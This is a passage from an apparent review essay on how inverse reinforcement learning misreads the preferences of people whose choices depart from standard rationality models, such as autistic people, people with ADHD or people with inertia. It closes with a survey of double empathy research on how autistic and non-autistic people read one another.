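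A machine that attributes someone's choices to a steep discount rate might offer them smaller rewards sooner. If the person is instead inconsistent, it would do better to ask again before acting. People with ADHD also differ from one another. Schulze, Coghill and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling ADHD's Presentation-Related Decision-Making*, pooled studies of decision-making by type of ADHD. The correlation with poorer decisions was 0.34 for people with both inattentive and hyperactive symptoms, and only about 0.1 for those with mainly one or the other. A single value of β for everyone with ADHD would therefore fit many of them badly.

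### Choosers who fit the model better

On some tasks, autistic people come closer to the standard model than non-autistic people do. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of choosing a over b depend only on those two options:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β(Q(a) − Q(b)))

The formula for a choice between two options includes only those options, so if a person prefers salmon to steak, adding frogs' legs to the menu shouldn't change that. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains that people violate it in a predictable way. When people choose between a USB drive with more capacity and one that lasts longer, adding a "decoy" that resembles one of the drives but is slightly worse tends to shift their choices towards that drive.

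Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark (2017), in *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions*, showed ten such pairs of products to 90 autistic adults and 212 others. Each pair appeared twice, once with a decoy favouring each product. The autistic group chose the same product both times more often, by 0.60 standard deviations. An algorithm using the Boltzmann rule would therefore misread the comparison group more often. If the decoys led someone to pick the bigger drive and later the longer-lasting one, the algorithm would infer that they hardly care which they get, or that they choose at random.

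The two groups weren't perfectly matched. The autistic participants scored higher on a reasoning test, averaging 10.8 out of 16 against 7.3. The comparison group came from a market-research panel, and Farmer and colleagues excluded 41 people from it for failing attention checks, compared with three autistic people. But the difference in consistency remained after they adjusted for reasoning ability, age and gender. They also compared people from the general population with very high and very low scores for autistic traits, and found a gap about half as large. Decoys clearly swayed both of those groups, so the difference is one of degree. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* recounts how researchers have also questioned the robustness of the decoy effect in consumer choices generally.

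Studies of framing have found a similar difference. People gamble more when a sure option is worded as a loss ("You lose €75" out of €100) than when it is worded as a gain ("You keep €25"). De Martino and colleagues reported in 2008 that autistic people showed less of this effect, and later researchers have found the same. In *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts*, Molins, Ben-Hassen Jemni and colleagues (2024) tested 27 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults. The non-autistic group gambled on 53 per cent of trials worded as losses and 29 per cent of those worded as gains, compared with 36 and 31 per cent for the autistic group.

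The same participants then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split €20 and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. Over 45 offers, many of them unfair, the autistic group accepted an average of about 21 and the non-autistic group 14. Molins and colleagues fitted a model with a noise parameter like β to these choices and found no significant difference in that parameter between the groups. The autistic participants were less swayed by wording, but their choices showed no sign of being less noisy.

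The paper's title calls the autistic group's decisions "highly logical and non-emotional", which seems too strong. The typical spread within each group was more than 17 offers, far larger than the gap between the groups' averages. Earlier ultimatum-game studies also conflict with that description. One found no difference in what autistic people accept, and another found that they propose more generous splits.

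Farmer and colleagues found that the autistic group also took longer to decide, although this didn't account for their more consistent choices. A system that treats a few seconds of silence as an answer could therefore infer the wrong preferences for autistic people.

### Reporting one's own feelings

Asking people what they want avoids some of these problems, provided that they know and can say. Some people have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing their own feelings. It often comes up in research on autism, but many autistic people don't have it and some non-autistic people do. *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder* treats the two as separate. Its autistic participants showed a smaller framing effect even compared with non-autistic participants who had similar levels of alexithymia, so alexithymia couldn't account for the difference. Among the non-autistic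 participants, those with more alexithymia were less swayed by framing.

An algorithm that relies on ratings could easily treat alexithymia as indifference. Someone who answers "fine" to every question about how they feel gives it no information for distinguishing between options. Alexithymia also makes self-reports a less reliable standard for judging how well other people read emotions. When researchers score observers against a storyteller's own account of their feelings, an observer will lose marks for noticing a feeling that the storyteller can't name.

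People who have trouble naming their feelings may still have stable preferences. Someone might be unable to say how tea makes them feel but still choose it every afternoon, so their choices may be better evidence than their ratings. Ratings could be better evidence for someone with severe inertia, who may know exactly what they want but be unable to act on it. The preferences of people with both difficulties would be hard to learn from either choices or ratings, and a diagnosis or neurotype is not enough to show who they are.

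### Reward functions for impulsive drivers

IRL research has come closest to these groups by studying impulsivity, a trait that is part of ADHD but varies in everyone. In *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2024) had 47 adults play a driving game and used IRL to infer a reward function from how they drove. Their earlier conference abstract, *Measuring impulsivity using a real-time driving task and inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), reported that the inferred rewards suggested impulsive participants highly valued irrational or risky behaviour. This interpretation is natural if everyone plans equally far ahead, but a driver who looks only a couple of seconds ahead can take risks without valuing them.

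Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, reanalysed data from the same 47 drivers and added 52 people who played a road-crossing game. Standard IRL assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies that shared one reward function but added up its rewards over different time spans, from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead in the driving game. A second network learned to mix the policies in each situation. This raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 63 to 72 per cent for the drivers and from 55 to 65 per cent for the pedestrians. Measures based on the inferred planning depth correlated with self-reported anxiety and with motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking.

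This supports the idea that people differ in how they plan as well as in what they want, and that an algorithm can detect some of the difference from behaviour. The reward function Kim and colleagues inferred was consistent with the one standard IRL produced. So at least in these two games, a wrong assumption about foresight harmed predictions of what people would do more than estimates of what they wanted.

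## How far wrong does the inferred preference go when the assumed model does not fit?

Suppose someone values going out for the evening at 2 and staying in at 0. With β at 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts that they will go out on 88 per cent of evenings. But this person has the inertia that some autistic adults describe, and on 70 per cent of evenings they fail to get going whatever they want. They go out on only 30 per cent of the evenings that the rule predicts, which comes to about 26 per cent of all evenings. A learner that relies on the Boltzmann rule works back from that figure to a value for going out:

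ln(0.264 / 0.736) ≈ −1.02

The inferred preference has the wrong sign. The learner infers that this person prefers staying in, so a machine acting on that estimate would stop suggesting outings to someone who wants them. As with Lisa and her unread book, observing more evenings only makes the wrong estimate more precise, with its standard error falling from about 0.5 after 20 evenings to about 0.07 after 1,000.

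The size of the error depends on how often the person gets stuck:

| Evenings when they fail to start | Evenings when they go out | Value the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 79% | 1.34 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.87 |
| 40% | 53% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 70% | 26% | −1.02 |

The inferred preference changes sign at a failure rate of about 43 per cent. Someone who gets stuck on more than half of evenings can never appear to want to go out, however much they want to.

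This person is far from the assumed model. Since no model of people is exactly right, a more general worry is whether small mismatches also cause large errors. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) write that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model yields a mostly accurate reward function, and practically insurmountable if it doesn't.

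### Small errors in the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. They measure the mismatch between a person and a model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of each action a:

D = Σ_a P_person(a) × ln(P_person(a) / P_model(a))

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the going-out example, D is 0.03 for someone who fails to start on 10 per cent of evenings and about 1.0 for someone who fails on 70 per cent. The reward function depends on a list of numbers, θ, and the error is the squared distance between the learned list and the true one.

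The discouraging theorem covers any task with a continuous range of actions. For any set of demonstrations and any ε above zero, however small, there is a possible person for whom

D < ε in every situation, but ‖θ_learned − θ_true‖² > ½ × the largest possible ‖θ − θ′‖²

The proof depends on a rare but extreme departure from the assumed model. In Hong and colleagues' illustration, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. This person prefers low numbers and follows the Boltzmann rule, except that they give numbers in a tiny interval next to 1 a billion times the weight the rule assigns. The interval is so narrow that they hardly ever choose from it, so their behaviour almost exactly matches the model. But if the only demonstration the learner sees is a 1, it infers that the person prefers high numbers. The proof places departures like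 this exactly at the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to deviate in this way.

The encouraging theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity, with a constant c above zero. Under that condition,

average ‖θ_learned − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average D

The left-hand average is over the datasets the person might produce, and the right-hand average is over the situations they actually encounter. A better model that halves D also halves the upper bound on the error.

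The condition requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere by at least c, so the curve can't have two peaks or fall and then flatten out. Hong and colleagues explain the idea with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't switch them to vanilla. They also give a counterexample, a three-by-three grid on which moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

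Inertia also violates the condition, even though it passes the ice-cream test. As the value of going out rises, the probability of staying in falls towards 70 per cent and levels off, because the person gets stuck that often however much they want to go out. The encouraging theorem therefore doesn't apply to the person in the example.

Even where the theorem applies, the ceiling can be too high to be useful. For a person whose discount rate differs from the assumed one, Hong and colleagues show that

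D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ_model − γ_person| / ((1 − γ_model)(1 − γ_person))

With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.9, this allows D to be as high as 1,200. The grid tasks in Hong and colleagues' simulations had roughly those settings, and the squared reward error in them can't exceed 9 in any case.

The simulations gave much better results than the formula guarantees. When simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping off course, a small D went with a small reward error. Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players, then tested models ranging from near-perfect play to that policy. The reward error shrank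 as the model approached the human policy. This is good evidence that improving a model helps, at least when the model moves in a straight line towards the human policy. But because the ten players were pooled into one policy, the experiment can't show whether the reward error was much larger for some players than for others.

### Which departures each model tolerates

In the paper that called all three standard models misspecified, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which departures from each model are harmless. They assume that the learner has unlimited data, and they count a departure as harmless if the policies that are best under the learned reward function are also best under the true one. For the Boltzmann model, a departure is harmless if the person still takes every action at least occasionally and, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other. How they distribute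 their mistakes among the other actions doesn't matter. In the going-out example, the person stops meeting these conditions at the 43 per cent failure rate, where staying in becomes more likely than going out.

A harder test is whether the learned reward function ranks all policies correctly. The Boltzmann model can pass this test with a wrong value of β, and the maximum causal entropy model with a wrong noise setting, but neither can pass with any other error. The optimality model fails even the easier test if it is wrong in any way.

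To make trade-offs, a machine must estimate how strongly a person prefers an option as well as which option they prefer. Someone who gets stuck on 20 per cent of evenings still goes out on most evenings, so the learner correctly infers that they prefer going out. But it infers a value of 0.87 instead of 2. If a ticket costs the equivalent of 1, the learner will wrongly conclude that the evening isn't worth it to this person.

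A similar limit applies to people who are still learning how to act well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who knows only that such a person's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. In general, the observer can learn from the person's behaviour only which action they prefer in each situation, not how they rank the others. Guarantees about that ranking require a further assumption, such as the Boltzmann rule's assumption that the worse an action is, the less often the person chooses it.

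In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced pass-or-fail tests with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that whenever behaviour varies continuously with reward, as it does under the Boltzmann rule, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can shift the inferred reward function by a distance of almost 1.

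Two people can be nearly indifferent to going out and still have opposite preferences. One values it at 0.02 and goes out on 50.5 per cent of evenings, and the other values it at −0.02 and goes out on 49.5 per cent. Because the measure ignores how strong preferences are, the distance between their reward functions is 1, even though their behaviour differs by only one percentage point. A machine that confused these two people would do neither of them much harm.

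The result on discounting is more troubling. If the learner's discount rate is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which is no better than an unrelated function. Suppose a learner assumes a rate of 0.90 and infers a reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a rate of 0.90, the later penalty is worth exactly 900 on entry, so the two cancel. They don't affect predicted behaviour and can't be ruled out from the data. But if the person's rate is 0.89, the penalty is worth only 890 on entry, and the inferred reward function overvalues the room by 10. That error outweighs everything else the person cares about when everything else is worth around 2.

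Skalse and Abate prove the same for a learner that is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. They leave open whether it also holds for hyperbolic discounting, whose delay formula psychologists often use in ADHD research.

### Why the two groups disagree in tone

Hong and colleagues describe their message as optimistic, while Skalse and Abate see a "serious challenge" to using IRL to learn what people want. Their theorems are compatible. Hong and colleagues' encouraging result concerns the average error over datasets, and they assume that exactly one reward function fits best. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every reward function, so a single bad case counts as failure. They also allow many functions to fit equally well, which makes the example of the room with the false bonus possible.

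Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, and that ruling out contrived reward functions in advance might avoid some of the trouble. For example, a learner that preferred small rewards would probably never choose a reward function that gives a reward of 900 for entering a room. They object that Hong and colleagues' squared distance can be tiny between opposite preferences, such as 0.02 and −0.02, and huge between preferences that differ only in scale. They also call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and complain that nobody has shown it to be typical.

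For people who differ only slightly from the assumed model, Hong and colleagues are probably the better guide, since designers can exclude absurd reward functions. Neither group's results are reassuring for the person who stays in most evenings while wanting to go out, because that person's behavior violates both Hong and colleagues' condition and the weakest of Skalse and Abate's. Later researchers have tended to focus on the negative results. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, cites papers by both groups for the claim that reward inference can be "highly brittle".

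A more recent guarantee has a similar gap. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the usual assumptions by requiring only that some reward function near the true one explains what the person does. Given enough data, the learned reward function does about as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour would. But the function that explains the evenings at home assigns going out a value of −1.02, which isn't near the true value of 2. Matching the person's own behaviour would also be a poor result for someone who wants help doing better.

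### Knowing what kind of mistake to expect

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested larger departures by simulation. They couldn't use volunteers because nobody has an independent record of a real person's reward function to check the answer against, and because real people have a mixture of biases. They generated 20 small random environments and gave each simulated person one of 64 reward functions and one distortion in planning, such as optimism, short-sightedness or an exaggerated belief in their own control. They scored the learner by the probability it assigned to the true reward function after observing up to 30 actions.

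A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality did very badly, and could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. In one grid example, a person headed for a small nearby reward because they didn't plan far enough ahead to account for a bigger one. The learner inferred that they valued the small reward nearly as much as the big one.

In many of the tests, a learner that knew the type of distortion but had its size wrong still clearly beat one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Sometimes assuming a similar type was enough. Chan and colleagues simulated people who discounted the future steeply and people who gave full weight to the next few steps and none to anything later. A learner that mistook either kind for the other still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

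The going-out example behaves much like the cases Chan and colleagues simulated, which didn't include inertia. A learner that correctly assumes the person gets stuck on 70 per cent of evenings recovers the correct value of 2. If it assumes 60 per cent, it infers 0.67, and if it assumes 50 per cent, it infers 0.11. Both values are too low but have the right sign. Assuming too high a rate is riskier, because if the learner assumes 74 per cent, the person goes out more often than its model allows at any value, and the best-fitting value is infinite.

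Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the learner models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so the learner could infer almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they cared. Inertia, however, hides information. Even with a perfect model of it, a learner would need about 20 times as many evenings to estimate the value as precisely as for someone who never gets stuck, because most of the evenings at home would have happened anyway.

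### Options the person never had

A learner can correctly model how people choose and still be wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

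Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids that contained lava. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which ones the robot assumed were available. They measured regret, the reward lost because the robot learned from the wrong set of options instead of the right one. When the best route was in both sets, average regret was close to zero. When the robot assumed all of the person's options plus a better one that the person didn't have, average regret was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the robot also left out some of the person's options, and in one run it reached 24.7.

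The worst errors occurred when the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list. When someone had only two bad routes and took the slightly better one, the robot inferred that they liked long routes through lava. A misunderstanding about the task also caused errors. In another grid, the simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, while the robot treated it as one feature among several. The person walked through lava to reach the goal, although a route that stopped elsewhere would have avoided it, and the robot inferred the wrong preference from that choice.

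Inertia can be described in the same terms. On seven evenings in ten, the person can only stay in, but the learner assumes they could have gone out. It therefore records them as choosing the worse of the two options it assumes they had. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a generous set of options, because including too many usually did less damage than leaving some out. Their explanation depends on the person having at least two options, so the advice could backfire for someone who has only one.

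### Defaults and unseen differences

The same problems can arise when people compare two chatbot answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a formula for the log odds of a choice, the logarithm of the odds of picking one answer over the other:

log odds = default + attention × difference in value

The difference in value is the one the person would find after considering everything relevant. The default is a pull towards one option regardless of its merits, and attention determines how much the difference in value affects the choice. In the going-out example, with attention at 1, a value of 2 and a default of −3.02 predict the same choices as a value of −1.02 and no default. Xing proves that choices alone can't, in general, separate value, attention and default, however many choices the learner observes.

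Uneven attention can also put the wrong answer first. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst. A's advantages are subtle, so A beats B in 55 of 100 comparisons and C in 55 of 100. C has a flaw that is obvious when it is compared with B, so B beats C in 73 of 100. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But comparisons are usually turned into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. When every pair is compared equally often, the model ranks answers by total wins. B has 118 wins and A has 110, so the model ranks B first.

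People also differ in how sharply they respond to real differences. The steepness of that response, which plays the role of β, varied sixfold between people in a set of perceptual judgements that Xing analysed.

### Large errors inside a good average

Imagine 100 people who all value going out at 2. Ninety-five follow the Boltzmann rule, and five get stuck on 70 per cent of evenings. A learner that studies each person separately for long enough will be right about the 95 and will infer −1.02 for the five. Its average error is 0.15, which would be harmless if it were spread evenly, but all of it falls on the five people whose preference the learner has backwards.

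Freedman and colleagues' results are similarly skewed. The type of mismatch with the highest average regret had a median regret of zero, so a typical run showed no harm. They also proved that some mismatches cancel out on average, when the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few and the person would choose the same thing either way. The errors don't cancel out for someone whose options the robot always overestimates.

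Testing the learner's predictions wouldn't expose the problem either. A learner that puts the value of going out at −1.02 correctly predicts that the five will go out on 26 per cent of evenings. To discover that it has inferred their preferences wrongly, a tester would need evidence of what they want other than how often they go out, and would have to look at the errors person by person.

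## How well do autistic and non-autistic people read each other?

Psychologists who study how people read each other often have the evidence a tester would need in the going-out example. They can ask the person being observed what they felt, or tell them beforehand what to express, and compare that with what an observer inferred. For decades, most of them tested how well autistic people read non-autistic people, and many took low scores as a sign that autistic people lack theory of mind. Few tested how well non-autistic people read autistic people.

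In *On the ontological status of autism*, Milton (2012) traced the double empathy problem to differences in how autistic and non-autistic people experience the world. Milton expected the mismatch to feel worse to non-autistic people, who aren't used to it, than to autistic people, who meet it all the time. Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do you feel me?* that Milton based the argument on personal experience, anecdotes and a little qualitative research.

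Later researchers have turned Milton's argument into three predictions. Non-autistic people should read autistic people less well than they read each other. Autistic people should misread non-autistic people too, but the older deficit theory also predicts this, so confirming it wouldn't favor either theory. Autistic people should also read each other better than they read non-autistic people. Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023), in *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, call the prediction about non-autistic observers the key new one. They are less sure that the prediction about autistic people reading each other follows from Milton's argument at all.

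### Reading intentions from movement

In a standard test of theory of mind, people watch two triangles move around a screen and say what the triangles are doing to each other. A non-autistic designer made the usual films, so autistic viewers might have scored badly because they would have moved the triangles differently. For *Interaction Takes Two*, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) asked autistic and non-autistic adults to slide magnets under a table to make their own films of one triangle coaxing, mocking, seducing or surprising the other.

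Several months later, 22 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults of similar age, gender and IQ watched 48 of the films and rated how strongly each one showed each of the four actions. Their score was the rating for the intended action minus the average rating for the other three. Non-autistic viewers scored about 2.9 points higher on films by non-autistic people than on films by autistic people, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Autistic viewers did about equally well with both. The task was hard for everyone, with average scores of 7.1 for films by non-autistic people and 5.5 for films by autistic people, out of a possible 49.

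This supports the prediction about non-autistic observers, but not the prediction that autistic people read each other better. Autistic viewers interpreted films by other autistic people no better than films by non-autistic people, and no better than non-autistic viewers did.

In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster and colleagues repeated the task with 49 adults in the UK and 48 in Japan, using a touchscreen and a 100-point scale. Non-autistic viewers in the UK scored about 7 points lower on autistic people's films, with a 95 per cent interval from 16 points lower to 1 point higher. When the researchers added films of following, searching and dancing to the analysis, the estimated difference grew to about 9 points and the interval no longer included zero. In Japan the difference was 0.2 points.

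The British result is a fair replication of Edey and colleagues' main finding, but autistic viewers in the UK also scored about 4 points lower on autistic people's films than on non-autistic people's. It's unclear from the data whether the two groups of viewers really differed. The gap was also about as large for dancing as for teasing, and recognising a dance doesn't require working out what anyone thinks. Part of the gap may therefore have arisen because autistic people's films were harder for anyone to make out.

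### Reading reactions and feelings

In *How easy is it to read the minds of people with Autism* (2016), Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues secretly filmed the faces of 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic males aged 13 to 21 while a researcher told them a joke, kept them waiting, described a series of mishaps or paid them compliments. Thirty non-autistic adults then watched silent clips lasting about seven seconds and guessed which of these had happened. They guessed less accurately for the autistic group in the waiting (by 0.87 standard deviations), compliments (1.14) and mishaps (1.56) conditions. For the joke, the difference was too small to be reliable.

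Sheppard and colleagues tested whether autistic people were harder to read because they show less on their faces, by asking 20 other people to rate how expressive each clip was. These raters judged the autistic group less expressive only in response to compliments. In the waiting and mishap clips, the autistic group seems to have been about as expressive as the others, but in a way that observers found harder to interpret.

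The effects are large, but only five people from each group experienced each event. Observers were also scored on whether they identified the event, not the feeling. If an autistic teenager was amused by being kept waiting, an observer could read the amusement correctly and still guess wrongly that the teenager had heard a joke. Observers in this experiment used a behaviour model that links events to reactions, and that model fitted the autistic group less well. Sheppard and colleagues also cite a contrary 2015 result, in which observers identified autistic people's expressions more accurately than non-autistic people's, but rated them as more intense and less natural.

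Studies of empathic accuracy come closer to measuring whether an observer gets a feeling right, because they compare the observer's judgment with the person's own report. Cheang and colleagues showed clips of people describing emotional events to 81 adults from the general population. The viewers rated the strength of the narrator's emotion from moment to moment, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the narrator's own. For sadness, the average correlation was 0.91 with non-autistic narrators and 0.86 with autistic ones. For happiness, it was 0.87 and 0.78. The correlations did not differ reliably for anger, fear or neutral stories, and viewers were equally good at naming the emotions of autistic and non-autistic narrators.

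Viewers tracked autistic narrators slightly less well than non-autistic ones, but still closely. Only two autistic and two non-autistic people supplied the clips, so one narrator with an unusual way of showing happiness could have produced much of the difference. Cheang and colleagues didn't ask viewers whether they were autistic, but assumed from their average questionnaire score that they weren't.

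*Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, a later and larger study, is the best test so far of whether people read the feelings of their own neurotype better. It used more storytellers, five autistic and five non-autistic, and included both kinds of observer. Each of the 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic adults watched one storyteller of each neurotype. Neither the observer's neurotype nor the storyteller's made a reliable difference to accuracy. Autistic observers may have done relatively better with autistic storytellers, but the effect was very small (0.13 standard deviations) and fell just short of statistical significance.

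Autistic observers in that study also reported feeling less empathy than non-autistic observers, by 0.67 standard deviations, although they were about as accurate. People may not judge their own skill well. In a survey of 348 adults, Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson found that both groups thought they read their own neurotype better than the other, by 0.69 standard deviations among non-autistic people and 0.54 among autistic people. The experiments offer some support for the non-autistic group's belief and very little for the autistic group's.

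Sheppard and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same guessing task in which autistic observers did worse than non-autistic ones at reading non-autistic people. Cheang and colleagues cite an empathic-accuracy study in which autistic adults were less accurate only about anger. Autistic people do seem to have difficulty reading non-autistic people on some tasks, but the results for feelings suggest the difficulty is narrower than a general deficit.

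The result with silent clips may be the most relevant of these to preference learning. If the people who label feelings in training recordings resemble Sheppard and colleagues' observers and see only faces and gestures, they will probably mislabel autistic people's feelings more often than non-autistic people's.

### First impressions

Observers also decide within seconds whether they like someone. *First Impressions Towards Autistic People* (2025) pooled 221 results from 21 articles and found that people formed less favourable impressions of autistic people than of non-autistic people. The difference was usually moderate to large, and it appeared with video, sound recordings and still photographs. It was larger when observers rated how appealing someone was as company than when they rated personality.

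Sasson and colleagues reported in 2017 that the bias disappeared only when observers had just a written transcript of what a person had said. Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023), in *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, take this to mean that observers were reacting to how autistic people came across and not to what they said. The pooled results are consistent with this.

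People can understand someone well and still dislike them, but misreading someone and forming a bad impression of them may be connected. Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019), in *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, asked new observers to rate people from the silent clips whose readability had already been measured. The harder someone was to read, the less favourably observers rated them, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.63 in two studies. This was true whether or not the person was autistic. Perhaps people dislike those they can't read, although an unusual manner could also separately make someone harder to read and less likeable.

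Jones and colleagues tested whether outsiders notice when a conversation between an autistic and a non-autistic person goes less well. They showed 102 non-autistic students videos of strangers getting to know each other for five minutes, without telling the students who was autistic. On a scale from 1 to 8, the students rated the smoothness of conversations between two non-autistic people at 5.1 and of mixed conversations at 4.6. They also enjoyed the mixed conversations less, rating them 3.9 compared with 4.8. Conversations between two autistic people fell in between and didn't differ reliably from either.

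The students, who had not taken part in the conversations, also tended to rate autistic people less favourably than their conversation partners had. Neither kind of rating necessarily shows whose company people want. *Social motor synchrony and interactive rapport in autistic, non-autistic, and mixed-neurotype dyads* cites evidence that autistic people often prefer to socialise with other autistic people even when they rate them as more awkward.

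### Passing on information

The best-known evidence for Milton's account came from a version of the game Telephone. One person hears a story and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and the researchers count how many details remain. In an experiment that Crompton and colleagues published in 2020, chains of autistic people preserved about as much as chains of non-autistic people, and chains that alternated between autistic and non-autistic people lost details faster.

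That experiment had 72 participants in only nine chains of eight. The original analysis treated the 72 scores as separate observations, but once somebody drops a detail, people further down the chain can't pass it on. One forgetful person near the start of a mixed chain could have greatly affected the result.

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. They tested 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of up to six. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. They chose a sample large enough for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect two-thirds the size of the original, and their statistical model allowed for dependence within a chain.

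Mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data for the story were about 8 times more probable under a model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it, and the data for the factual passage were 125 times more probable. This is fairly strong evidence that the type of chain made little or no difference.

Autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster than non-autistic chains, which nobody had predicted. By the fitted model's estimates, non-autistic chains lost about 9 points out of 30 between the first and sixth person, and autistic chains lost about 13. The difference was only just statistically significant and didn't appear with the factual passage, so it may be a fluke.

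Crompton and colleagues suspect that a more varied sample hid the effect of neurotype. Their participants differed more in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ than those in the 2020 study, and people may communicate better with others who resemble them in some of these ways. Adjusting for IQ, gender and ethnicity didn't change the result, but the experiment couldn't test whether matching people on gender or ethnicity would have helped. The participants were also younger than those in 2020. If younger autistic people mask more, as some research suggests, their masking may have smoothed conversations with non-autistic partners, to their own detriment.

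In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) had 310 people in chains show each other how to twist a 24-piece puzzle into the shape of a dog. Again, the type of chain made no difference to how many pieces ended up in the right place. The participants appear to be the same as in the story experiment, since both papers describe 154 autistic adults with an average age of 28.68 at the same three universities. The puzzle therefore extends the result to another task but isn't an independent replication.

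The replication removes the main support for the claim that information gets lost between neurotypes. It doesn't support the deficit theory either, because autistic people still passed information to one another about as well as non-autistic people did, except that they lost information from the story faster. It also doesn't contradict the experiments with triangles and silent clips, because someone can repeat a story accurately without noticing whether the person who told it was bored or upset.

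Together with the results from transcripts, this suggests that autistic and non-autistic people understand each other better through words than through manner. A system that asks an autistic person what they want might therefore make fewer mistakes than one that tries to infer it from their face. The narrators in Cheang and colleagues' clips were talking about their feelings, and viewers still followed the autistic ones slightly less well, so asking isn't a complete solution. Everyone in the chains could speak, and their average IQ was high, so the results may not apply to autistic people who speak little or have an intellectual disability.

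### Rapport and disclosure

People can exchange information successfully without enjoying it. Crompton and colleagues asked everyone in the chains to rate their rapport with their partners from 0 to 500. Storytellers in non-autistic chains gave ratings about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Among listeners, the differences were 22 and 21 points, though the 21-point difference fell just short of significance. Rapport was highest in non-autistic chains, as Milton's account predicts, but it was no better in autistic chains than in mixed ones.

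A group task produced a different result. In *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* (2025), Foster, Ackerman and colleagues had 143 people build towers in groups of four. Members of all-autistic groups found the task friendlier and more enjoyable than members of mixed groups did. Autistic people reported lower rapport when they worked with non-autistic people, while non-autistic people's ratings were similar either way. This is nearly the opposite of Milton's expectation that the mismatch would trouble non-autistic people more. Building a tower together involves more interaction than retelling a passage, which might explain why neurotype mattered more here.

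Crompton and colleagues also told two-thirds of participants whether their partners were autistic. The rest gave rapport ratings about 20 points lower when listening and 18 points lower when telling, although the difference for telling narrowly missed significance. Knowing made no detectable difference to how much information participants passed on. The researchers didn't assign people to these conditions at random, so a small effect like this could partly reflect differences between the people who came on different days.

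In a study by Rum and colleagues, an autistic storyteller recorded two introductions to the same story about a relationship that had ended, and mentioned being autistic in only one of them. Students randomly assigned to hear that introduction judged his specific emotions more accurately, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were keener to meet him and hear another story. They were no better at following how positive or negative he felt from second to second.

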